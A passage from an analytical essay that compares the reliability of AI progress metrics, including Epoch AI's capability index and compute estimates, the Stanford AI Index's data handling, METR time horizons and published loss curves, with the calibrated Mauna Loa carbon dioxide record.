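The changelog is less helpful on the rise in the citation threshold for notable models, from 1,000 in the 2024 guide to 5,000 by June 2026. As of late May 2026 it had three entries, from June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025. Citations do not come up in any of them, or in the 2024 guide's edit history, which runs to February of that year. The number may have changed in June 2024, when the changelog records a restructuring "for clarity". Unless Epoch AI raised the threshold in the last few weeks before mid-June 2026, it did not log the change.

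The guide had four criteria: best performance, citations, historical relevance and significant use. Besides the change to citations, the current list adds training cost and the discretion of Epoch AI's staff.

Such changes can alter a trend. Suppose that staff applied the higher threshold only to new models. Models from 2015 would then be listed as notable under a lower threshold than models from 2025, much like a carbon dioxide record that switches scales halfway. If staff also removed older models that fell below the new threshold, yearly counts of notable models made before the change would no longer match current counts. A researcher can easily correct for either problem by applying one threshold to the whole database, which includes models that are not notable and has a field for citations. But the researcher has to know that the threshold changed, and would look for that in the changelog.

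### Joining tests that wear out

Tests of AI models raise a different problem of comparability, because they become less precise as models master them, usually within one to three years by Epoch AI's estimate. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a deliberately simple calculation. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, would determine a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% would determine it only to within 4 points.

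The ECI gets around this by linking old tests to new ones. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. Together they predict the model's score:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

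On this S-shaped curve, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4 points. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar ability, but it also stops being useful sooner as models improve.

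Models with scores on several tests link those tests to one another. For example, a model might score 88% on an old test and 12% on a new one, where both tests have a slope of 0.1. By the formula, the model is 20 points above the old test's difficulty and 20 points below the new one's, so the new test is 40 points harder. An early model that scored 50% on the old test and a recent one that scores 50% on the new test are then 40 points apart, even though they have no test in common. The real calculation fits all the models and benchmarks at once. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index listed 41 benchmarks in June 2026.

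NOAA used the same kind of overlap when it changed the instruments it uses to calibrate its cylinders. For about 12 months, it ran tertiary standards on both the old infrared analyzers and the new laser system. NOAA also had the manometer as an independent reference, but AI monitors have no way to determine how hard a test is apart from the tests themselves.

The ECI's units are arbitrary too. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and scores all other models relative to these two. In theory, a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this depends on the S-shaped curve being the right one, whereas a step of 10 ppm needs no such assumption. Epoch AI warns that a model's score can shift slightly when results for other models come in, and that it may revisit the two fixed points. Anyone who quotes an ECI score should therefore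 give its date.

### The Bayesian revision

In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. The new method is Bayesian. It starts with a very wide range of possible values for each capability and difficulty, and uses the test scores to work out how probable each value is. A model's published score is the average of its range, and the 90% interval leaves out the top and bottom 5%. The calculation doesn't use a model's release date, developer or compute.

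Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that scores shifted by only about 1 point on average among models stronger than GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The main improvement is in the error estimates, which now allow direct comparisons between models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Without these probabilities, readers might be tempted to treat any difference between two scores as real.

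A limitation of the intervals is that the two fixed models are treated as having no uncertainty, so every other model's interval describes only its position relative to those two.

The new method's S-shaped curve never reaches 100%, so Epoch AI changes perfect scores to 99.9% before the calculation. On a test with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9% would by itself put a model 69 points above the test's difficulty, while 99% would put it only 46 points above. The calculation allows for noise, which reduces the effect, and Epoch AI includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Tim H (2026) argued in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the cutoff still affects the results. This concern deserves attention because the strongest models have the most scores near 100%, and the data give no reason to prefer 99.9% to another cutoff.

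### Turning error into time

A factor of 10 and a tenth of a ppm have no common unit, but both become lengths of time when set against the trend. If a quantity grows g-fold a year, it is gᵗ times larger after t years. An estimate that is k times too high is therefore what the trend would reach t years later, where gᵗ = k. Solving for t gives:

error in years = ln k ÷ ln g

For training compute, g is 5, the rate that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave on November 5, 2026. Carbon dioxide rises by a roughly steady amount, about 2 ppm a year according to Hall and colleagues, so its error in ppm only has to be divided by 2. The ECI of the best models has risen by 14 points a year since the arrival in September 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

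| Error | Size | Equivalent time on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| WMO target for northern laboratories | 0.1 ppm | 18 days |
| Uncertainty of the carbon dioxide scale | 0.17 ppm | 1 month |
| Change from X2007 to X2019 | 0.18 ppm | 1 month |
| Average change in ECI from the Bayesian revision | About 1 point | 4 weeks |
| Training compute, Confident | 3 times | 8 months |
| Training compute, Likely | 10 times | 17 months |
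| Training compute, Speculative | 31 times | 26 months |

The compute figures depend somewhat on the growth rate. A Speculative error equals 2.5 years of growth if compute grows fourfold a year and 1.9 years if it grows sixfold, the two ends of Epoch AI's interval.

Even a Confident estimate is thus about 14 times less precise, in time, than the WMO's target. The bands are often too wide to show which of two models released six months apart used more compute. The ECI is much more precise in time. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, so the error is at most about six weeks in either direction. But that interval covers only the noise in the test scores, not the possibility that the tests are a poor guide to ability. The compute bands have no such gap, because they estimate the number of FLOPs itself rather than a proxy for it.

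### Errors that cancel and errors that bend the trend

A trend can be far more accurate than the entries behind it. If the errors are random and independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and a line through many of them will pass close to the truth. For N models spread evenly over T years, the standard error of the slope is roughly:

3.5 × s ÷ (T × √N)

Here s is the typical error of one entry, in orders of magnitude. If every model is rated only Likely, s is about 0.6. With 100 such models over six years and true compute growth of fivefold a year, the line would still show growth of between 4.4-fold and 5.7-fold a year nine times out of ten. Epoch AI's published interval of fourfold to sixfold is a little wider, as expected, because the models also differ in actual size.

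A constant bias does not average out, but it does not change the slope of the trend. If every compute estimate were double the true value, all the points on a logarithmic plot would move up by the same distance. The growth rate would still be right, but compute would reach any given level about five months later than the record shows. That could matter for a legal threshold set in FLOP, though not for a claim about the pace of growth.

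A bias that grows over time changes the slope, and adding more entries cannot fix it. Suppose that Epoch AI's estimates were correct on average in 2020 but were double the true values by 2026. A true growth rate of 4.5-fold a year would then look like fivefold. This could happen if developers published less and staff filled the gaps with overly high assumptions. Anthropic has said that outside estimates of its models' compute have typically been too high, but this affects the slope only if the excess has grown.

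The carbon dioxide record also has biases of this kind, but they are very small. The old scale was too low by 0.11 ppm at 320 ppm and by 0.19 ppm at 420 ppm, so it understated the 100 ppm rise between them by 0.08 ppm. The primary standards could also be drifting by up to about 0.08 ppm per decade, which repeated manometer measurements cannot detect. Carbon dioxide rises by about 20 ppm per decade, so such a drift would change the slope by at most 0.4%.

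Nobody can set such a limit for the ECI. Developers can train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do so more aggressively. Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which protects the index against developers who publish only their best scores, but a model trained for a test will do well whoever runs it. If training for the tests has become more common, the index overstates the pace of progress. The ECI of the best models rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A burst of training for the tests from late 2024 onward would have widened that difference, as would a real acceleration.

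## Compiling an annual report from other people's data

Most of the numbers in the AI Index come from other organizations. Its accuracy depends on the quality of their data and on how a small staff at Stanford handles it before publication.

### From side project to institution

The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which the computer scientist Eric Horvitz and his wife, Mary, had endowed at Stanford. AI100 published its first review of the field in 2016, and its organizers wanted a steadier supply of data to go with such reviews. Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science, came up with the idea for an index. He thought people were "flying blind" when they discussed AI.

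Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* (2017) compares the new index to gross domestic product and the S&P 500. The comparison was generous, because those are single numbers with settled definitions, while the Index started with at least 18 separate measures, including published papers, course enrollments, job openings and media mentions. Shoham acknowledged that the first edition was still very US-centric.

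The project soon moved to its present home, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) came out under the name of Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative, and the new institute released the next edition in December 2019. That edition already ran to 291 pages, according to infoDOCKET's *Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Releases AI Index 2019 Report* (2019).

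Shoham's first steering committee consisted of himself, Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI. Clark and Perrault were co-directors by the time of *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021). All four original members still serve on the committee, which now has 18 members. Perrault chairs it with Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California. Five members list a company among their affiliations, including Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, and James Manyika of Google.

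### How an edition is made

Stanford HAI announced its latest annual report, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, on April 13, 2026. The report has nine chapters and more than 400 pages. Seven named staff and researchers, two of them students, wrote the text, with some help from ChatGPT and Claude in editing drafts. Epoch AI, GitHub, LinkedIn, Lightcast, McKinsey, Quid and Zeki supplied data. The staff also draw on public databases and post the data behind the charts online.

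How much work they do on a number varies a great deal:

| Subject | Where the data come from | What the Index's staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models | Epoch AI's database | Count them by country, sector and company |
| AI papers | OpenAlex, an open catalog of research | Pick out the AI papers with a text classifier |
| AI patents | A database of the European Patent Office | Identify AI patents by keywords and patent codes |
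| Conference attendance | Conference websites and organizers | Collect the totals and add them up |
| Emissions from training | Chip numbers and training times, from Epoch AI or developers' papers | Calculate the emissions |
| Benchmark scores | Leaderboards, company papers and blog posts | Compile them |

The appendix states a working assumption on page 390 that the benchmark scores companies report "are accurate and factual." But Perrault and Gil write in their introduction that independent testing does not always confirm what developers report. A staff of seven can't rerun every test, so an assumption like this is hard to avoid. It would be more useful to state it beside the charts.

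### Where the 91% comes from

One of the edition's main findings is that companies produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025 (93 of 102, or 91.2%). Epoch AI's staff found the models, decided which were notable, and recorded who had made them. The Index's staff took a copy of Epoch's database on April 22, 2026, and counted the models.

The count therefore uses Epoch AI's definition of a notable model, which favors companies in the most recent year. A company's new model can qualify within weeks through its training cost or number of users. University models seldom cost a million dollars to train or attract a million users, and 5,000 citations usually take years to collect. A university model can still qualify quickly by achieving a state-of-the-art result, but some academic models from 2025 will probably qualify only later. The 91% partly reflects this definition, though companies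 would very likely still dominate under any reasonable one.

Readers of the Index can't easily see this, because it describes the citation criterion only as "high citation rates." *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of how scientists adopt AI models, used an earlier copy of the same database, with 2,100 models. It gave the old threshold of 1,000 citations, so neither publication states the current one.

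The report's list of top takeaways also makes the definition less precise by referring to "notable frontier models." The figure covers all notable models, and Epoch AI uses "frontier" as a separate label.

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) happens to have two versions based on different copies of the database, so readers can compare them to test how stable the figures are. The chapter as first released used a copy from February 12, and the later version uses one from April 22, ten weeks newer.

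| Notable models of 2025 | February 12 copy | April 22 copy |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 95 | 102 |
| From industry | 87 | 93 |
| Industry's share | 91.6% | 91.2% |
| From the United States | 50 | 59 |
| From China | 30 | 35 |
| From South Korea | 5 | 8 |

Industry's share hardly changed, so that figure is fairly robust. The American count rose by nine, or 18%, while the total rose by only seven, which suggests that Epoch AI changed some existing entries as well as adding new ones. The suggested citation for the later version is still dated April 2026, so a writer who cites "the 2026 AI Index" for the number of American models could mean either 50 or 59.

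The newer data also contradicted one of the chapter's conclusions. Both versions say that fewer notable models came out in 2025 than in 2024. That was true of the February data, which showed 98 models for 2024 and 95 for 2025. The staff later updated the chart with the April data, which showed 98 for 2024 and 102 for 2025, but didn't change the sentence.

The problem will recur every year, because Epoch AI can take months to add lesser-known models. The latest year in any edition is likely to be incomplete, which will bias comparisons with earlier years toward showing a decline. A footnote says that counts may differ from those in the previous edition because Epoch AI keeps adding models, but it doesn't mention that the additions fall mostly on the latest year. Every yearly total from 2014 to 2024 was the same in both versions of the chart.

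The revision did fix a mistake about water. The first version estimated that answering queries to OpenAI's GPT-4o might use more water in a year than 12 million people drink, and the later version changed this to 1.2 million. The Index's upper estimate for GPT-4o is about 1.58 million cubic meters a year, which would give each of 12 million people about a third of a liter a day, far less than anyone needs.

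The Index also uses Epoch AI's counts to compare countries. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) lists the number of notable models as one indicator and the balance between academic and industrial models as another, so an error in Epoch AI's list would affect a country's results twice.

### The Grok 4 estimate

The Index's staff also make their own estimates of emissions. They estimate that training xAI's Grok 4 released 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that includes other greenhouse gases, weighted by how much they warm the climate. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) likens this to driving 17,000 cars for a year.

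The method multiplies the hours the chips ran by the power each chip draws and by the emissions from each unit of electricity. The staff used a calculator published in 2019 and substituted the older A100 for newer chips such as Nvidia's H100, which xAI used for Grok 4. The substitution matters because an A100 is rated at 400 watts and an H100 at 700.

Epoch AI has published its own estimate for Grok 4, about 154,000 tons, or roughly twice as much. It starts from 246 million hours of H100 time. The Index's staff almost certainly started from the same number, since their figure can be reproduced to the ton:

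246 million hours × 0.4 kilowatts × 0.74 kilograms per kilowatt-hour = 72,816 tons

The 0.74 is worked out backward from the Index's total, and it would be very unlikely to come out at exactly two decimal places if the other two inputs were wrong. The same power and emissions figures also fit the Index's estimate of 59,200 tons for Grok 3, which corresponds to exactly 200 million hours.

With the inputs known, the gap between the two estimates can be taken apart:

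| Step | Emissions (tons) |
|---|---|
| The Index's estimate | 72,816 |
| Use the H100's power instead of the A100's | 127,000 |
| Add other hardware and cooling, and allow for chips running below full power | 233,000 |
| Use Epoch AI's figure for gas-fired electricity, 0.49 kilograms per kilowatt-hour | 154,000 |

The wrong chip alone makes the Index's estimate 43% too low. Leaving out the other equipment lowers it further, though the staff may have intended a narrower definition, since they explicitly exclude idle infrastructure and chip manufacturing. The higher emissions figure for electricity offsets part of the shortfall.

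Epoch AI's estimate is better because it uses the right chip and the gas power that xAI's data center relied on. But it isn't an independent check on the Index's estimate, because both depend on the 246 million hours that Epoch AI inferred from xAI's often vague public statements. Epoch AI warns of significant uncertainty and rounds its headline figure to 150,000 tons. The Index gives its figure to five digits, although that figure may be off by a factor of two or more.

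This makes little difference to the long-run trend. The Index puts the emissions from training AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, at 0.01 tons, so the increase since then is several millionfold on either estimate. The comparison with cars depends much more on which estimate is used, since Epoch AI's figure would raise the number of cars from 17,000 to about 36,000.

### Following one series from 2017 to 2026

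The number of AI papers should be an easy series to follow, because it appears in both the first and latest editions of the Index, and the 2026 report states that the Index has tracked publications "consistently over time."

In 2017 the staff counted computer science papers indexed under the term "Artificial Intelligence" in Scopus, a database owned by the publisher Elsevier. Analytics India Magazine reported that the annual number had grown more than ninefold since 1996, and that Scopus held 200,237 papers with that term in total. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* put the growth in peer-reviewed AI papers between 1998 and 2018 at more than 300%, or a little over fourfold. The two-year difference in starting dates can hardly account for a gap that large, so the two editions must be based on different sets of papers.

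Since 2025 the source has been OpenAlex. The staff run a classifier over the titles and abstracts of computer science papers to find those on any of more than 2,000 AI topics. This method gives about 102,000 AI papers for 2013 and 258,000 for 2024. The 2024 count is higher than the number of AI papers from all years that Scopus held in 2017. Some of that difference is real growth, but much of it must come from the broader definition, since the new count for 2013 alone is half the old total.

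So a reader can't track the number of AI papers by taking one figure from each edition. It is safer to take the whole series from the newest edition, where the staff have applied one method to every year from 2013 to 2024. In that series the number of papers grows by about 9% a year. Going back to the 1990s requires the old series, and the reader would have to work out a conversion from the years that both series cover. NOAA, by contrast, provided a conversion formula when it changed its carbon dioxide scale.

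The Index flags some changes of method. For example, earlier editions used internet addresses to locate software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Many users in China and Hong Kong disguise their location, so the staff now use the locations those users give in their profiles, and a footnote explains why.

Even a series that the staff collect themselves needs care. Attendance at the major AI conferences came to about 101,000 in 2025, but that includes 7,730 people at the International Conference on Computer Vision, which meets only in odd-numbered years, so part of any rise from 2024 comes from that conference's schedule. Virtual attendance also distorts the figures for the pandemic years.

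### Other compilations, and the carbon dioxide bulletins

Several other publications compile data on AI. The investor Nathan Benaich and his firm, Air Street Capital, publish the annual State of AI Report, a long slide deck of developments they consider important, with predictions for the following year. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs an online observatory that collects national AI policies and data from partners.

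The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is an expert review with more than 90 named authors and a British government report number. One author, Nestor Maslej, is also a researcher at the AI Index. A reader who finds the same claim in two of these publications should check whether both rely on the same source before treating it as confirmed.

The World Meteorological Organization's annual greenhouse gas bulletin also relies on other people's measurements, taken at stations in many countries. But the stations all measure carbon dioxide in the same unit and on a shared calibration scale, so the compilers can average the readings and spot a faulty station by comparing it with its neighbors.

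The AI Index's data suppliers do not share a scale, even when they use the same words. LinkedIn counts its members as "AI talent" if they list at least two AI engineering skills or have held an AI job. Zeki, a company that tracks researchers and engineers, counts only people with a record of contributing to new discoveries, and finds 658,000 outside China. An average of the two counts would be meaningless, and a disagreement between them would not show that either was wrong.

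## Having the numbers checked by someone else

A second organization measuring the same quantity can expose mistakes that the first might miss. The carbon dioxide record at Mauna Loa has had such a check since 1974. It is harder to tell which AI figures have been checked this way, because many that look separate come from the same source.

### Two records from one mountain

Federal agencies once wanted NOAA to take over all carbon dioxide monitoring, so Charles David Keeling had to justify continuing Scripps's measurements. According to the Scripps CO2 Program, he argued that NOAA's program might run into problems and that the readings were important enough to justify "two parallel sets of measurements" at one location. Keeling wanted a backup, but scientists can also use each record to check the other.

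NOAA's and Scripps's May averages agree closely. The 2025 averages come from Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Passes Another Milestone* (2025), and the 2026 averages come from UC San Diego. NOAA's 2024 average is its 2025 average minus the rise it reported in 2025.

| May | Scripps (ppm) | NOAA (ppm) | Difference (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 426.7 | 426.9 | 0.2 |
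| 2025 | 430.2 | 430.5 | 0.3 |
| 2026 | 432.00 | 432.3 | 0.3 |

NOAA's carbon dioxide figure is slightly higher than Scripps's each time, but a steady difference cancels out when one year is subtracted from the next. Both programs found a rise of 1.8 ppm in the latest year, down from 3.5 ppm (Scripps) and 3.6 ppm (NOAA) the year before. With only one program, the apparent slowdown might have been due to a drifting analyzer. Two analyzers are very unlikely to drift by the same amount at the same time, so the rise in carbon dioxide almost certainly did slow.

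Agreement between the two records checks only what the programs do separately. They have their own analyzers, flasks, staff and software, and different rules for choosing which hours to count. A fault in any of these would push the records apart, but it would have to be large enough to notice. The fault that NOAA corrected in 2021 was about 0.18 ppm, less than the usual gap between the programs, and the clearest outside evidence of it came from gases that another institute had prepared by weighing.

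Both programs also sample the air of the same mountain, so any local influence that got past their filters could affect both. Stations elsewhere in the world guard against that. A second program also doesn't protect against losing the site. Both records stopped when lava cut off the observatory in November 2022. Scripps and NOAA then set up instruments on the summit of Maunakea, the neighboring volcano, and NOAA staff flew to Mauna Loa by helicopter in 2023 to restart measurements there.

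The two records also partly share a calibration, mostly in the older data. An error in the early Scripps standards would make both records wrong without making them disagree. NOAA now relies on its own manometer, so recent agreement is stronger evidence than agreement in the 1970s.

### When two publications have one source

When the same AI statistic appears in two reports, the second is often a copy. Two different figures can also share a source. The AI Index's and Epoch AI's emissions estimates for Grok 4 differ, but both use Epoch AI's number of chip-hours. If that number were twice the true one, both estimates would be twice as high as they should be.

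If two groups separately estimate a model's training compute, and each is typically off by a factor of three, their results will usually differ noticeably. Agreement within 10% is therefore some evidence that both are close to the truth. If one group copies the other, the results will match exactly however large the error is, so the match shows only that the second group found the estimate credible.

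Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI, falls somewhere between a copy and a second measurement. The company published scores on it in December 2026, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, lists several of them. They can be set beside an earlier table from Epoch AI, whose newest model dates from December 2025:

| Model | Epoch AI's ECI | Anthropic's AECI |
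|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version in Epoch AI's table) | 128.3 | 127 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 (fixed) | 130 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137.2 | 137 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.6 | 140 |
| o1 | 142.3 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 146.8 | 149 |

Excluding the fixed model, the scores differ by about 1 point on average and by 2.2 at most. This is reassuring about Epoch AI's data collection and arithmetic, but much less so about its approach, because an index built on the same principle would have the same weaknesses, such as relying on tests that developers have trained their models to pass.

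METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also used this index when it published a graph of AECI scores to show progress at Anthropic. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph without METR's trend lines and with different groups of models, and worried that the original had framed the data too strongly. That is useful criticism of how METR read the scores, but Epoch AI, Anthropic and METR are not three independent sources for the graph, because the scores rely on a single method.

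### Measuring ability another way

METR's best-known series is much more independent of Epoch AI. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. The length of a task is the time that a person needs for it. METR runs models on software tasks with known human times and fits a curve of this kind for each model:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

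Here t is the time a person takes to do a task, h is the model's horizon, and b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the chance is 50%. Hours are easier to understand than ECI points, since a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours.

An outside statistician has checked how METR calculates time horizons from test results. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons for 26 models on 228 tasks. METR assumes that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the data. He found that difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than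 going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. His estimates also predicted held-back results better than METR's did. Because he reanalyzed existing results, he could detect a poor choice of curve but not errors in the measured human times.

METR's trend broadly matches the ECI. Epoch AI calculates that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. Epoch AI calls the two results consistent. Both show that progress sped up in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived, but the speedups differ a lot in size and began six months apart. Fithian's flat stretch might account for part of the difference. Models crossing it would gain horizon with little improvement in ability, which would make the earlier progress look faster and the later acceleration smaller.

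METR has since added its own index, the MCI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports it alongside the time horizons, and the paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." The best models become too capable for METR's tests to measure well, as they do with the ECI's, and METR's kind of test also requires people to spend hours or days on each new task.

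Artificial Analysis also runs its own tests of commercial models and combines the results into an index. Its scores are a good check on Epoch AI's ranking of models that are on sale at the same time. They are less useful for checking the pace of progress over several years, because the company replaces tests that become too easy for the models, so scores from different versions of the index are not directly comparable.

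None of these is a parallel record in the way NOAA's is. Scripps and NOAA both report ppm, so a difference of 0.3 ppm between them has a definite meaning. ECI scores and time horizons use different scales, so only the shapes of their trends can be compared. If the shapes differ, either measure could be faulty, or one kind of ability could have grown faster than another.

### OpenAI's loss curve

That ambiguity became important in November 2026, when OpenAI released data that only a developer could have. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood.

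Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how well it predicts text kept out of training, and a lower loss means better prediction. The model assigns a probability to each piece of text that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A model that gave the right continuation a probability of one half every time would have a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. The loss is also called log-perplexity.

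OpenAI measured loss on a fixed set of its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

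The ECI did not speed up nearly as much. One possible reason is a fault in OpenAI's measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI had only a little held-out text. He adds that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected an artifact, but he doubts it. He also reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into pieces. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it might distort comparisons with GPT-4 but can't by itself explain a break in 2026.

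A better reason is that loss and the ECI measure different things. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens what works. Loss does not reflect this stage. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have losses of 0.902 to 0.904, yet their scores on Anthropic's index rise from 127 to 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A monitor that relied on loss would have missed nearly all of the large improvement from GPT-4o to o3.

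Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a further possible explanation from a METR note of December 5. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from producing many pieces of text, as they do when they reason through a problem, while loss is measured one piece at a time. METR says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports. So the disagreement is still unexplained, and it does not show that the ECI is wrong.

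Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own loss curve. The two companies' values are not comparable, because each uses its own text and units, but the ratio between an early slope and a late one doesn't depend on the units. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists losses of 0.313 in March 2023, 0.279 in February 2025, 0.250 in April 2026, and 0.225 in November 2026 for an unreleased model. The loss therefore fell by about 0.018 a year from 2023 to early 2025 and at a rate of about 0.043 a year from April to November 2026, which is roughly two and a half times as fast, based on only a few points. Both curves get steeper, OpenAI's far more so, but they describe different models, and neither company's figures can confirm the other's.

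### Anthropic's ceiling on training compute

Kaplan's post also provided the most direct recent test of outside estimates of training compute. He wrote that Anthropic had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said the same that day and added that many of the models had used considerably less. He later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

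It would be natural to look up these models in Epoch AI's database and see how far off each entry was. Anthropic's statement doesn't allow that. It gives a ceiling instead of a number, and "most" leaves open which models were below it. But it is possible to work out how high an entry would have to be for the ceiling to contradict it, given the confidence bands:

| Band | Lowest entry that a true value below 10²⁶ FLOP would contradict |
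|---|---|
| Confident | About 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Likely | 10²⁷ |
| Speculative | About 3 × 10²⁷ |

Anthropic's statement would put an estimate rated Likely outside its band only if that estimate were twice the one for Grok 4, the largest known training run. An estimate rated Speculative would have to be about six times the Grok 4 figure. The bands are so wide that an estimate could be several times too high and still count as a success.

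One outside estimate shows what being too high looked like in practice. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion of the disclosure, he revised his assumptions. Putting his old and new ones into the formula of six operations per parameter for each token gives:

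| Input | Before the disclosure | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for each token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The estimate drops by a factor of four. None of the assumptions, old or new, is unusual. Nesov also lowered his figure for how efficiently Anthropic's chips run, since he had inferred the size of the model partly from what it costs to operate. He still thinks the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is consistent with the word "most".

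In fairness to Epoch AI, it never offered precise figures for secretive developers. It marks "Speculative" estimates with a question mark on its graphs and asks readers to report mistakes. A factor of four falls within its definition of "Likely".

Anthropic's complaint, though, was that the estimates tended to err in one direction. If N estimates share a bias b and each also has a random error of typical size s, both in orders of magnitude, the typical error of their average is:

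√(b² + s² ÷ N)

For 100 estimates with the random error of the Likely band, s is about 0.6, so without bias their average would be off by a factor of only about 1.15. If the estimates also all tended to be three times too high, b would be 0.48, and the average would be off by a factor of three, or about eight months of growth. A shared bias is quite plausible because people who estimate the compute of closed models tend to make the same assumptions about chips, data and efficiency.

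The bias may also grow. Epoch AI infers compute from test scores by assuming that models use compute with similar efficiency. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese news article, reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals. If he is right, Epoch AI's method would overstate the compute of Claude models, and the error would grow with Anthropic's lead in efficiency. Kaplan thinks a developer might even stay at the frontier of ability without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a single run.

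In that case the record could be accurate and still mislead. Epoch AI ranks frontier models by training compute, so one of the most capable models can drop out of the group if it needed little compute. Compute for the largest training runs could keep growing fivefold a year even if those runs no longer produced some of the best models. Anthropic's disclosure may be less a reason to correct individual entries than to stop reading compute as a measure of progress.

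The disclosure also needs checking, because Anthropic is its only source and has a stake in the argument. The company wants lawmakers to lower the threshold for regulating a model from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and the claim that powerful models fall below the current threshold supports that proposal. Reporting rapid gains in efficiency also makes the company look good. But McCandlish says that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers and that publishing the figure hurts the company competitively, which makes exaggeration somewhat less likely.

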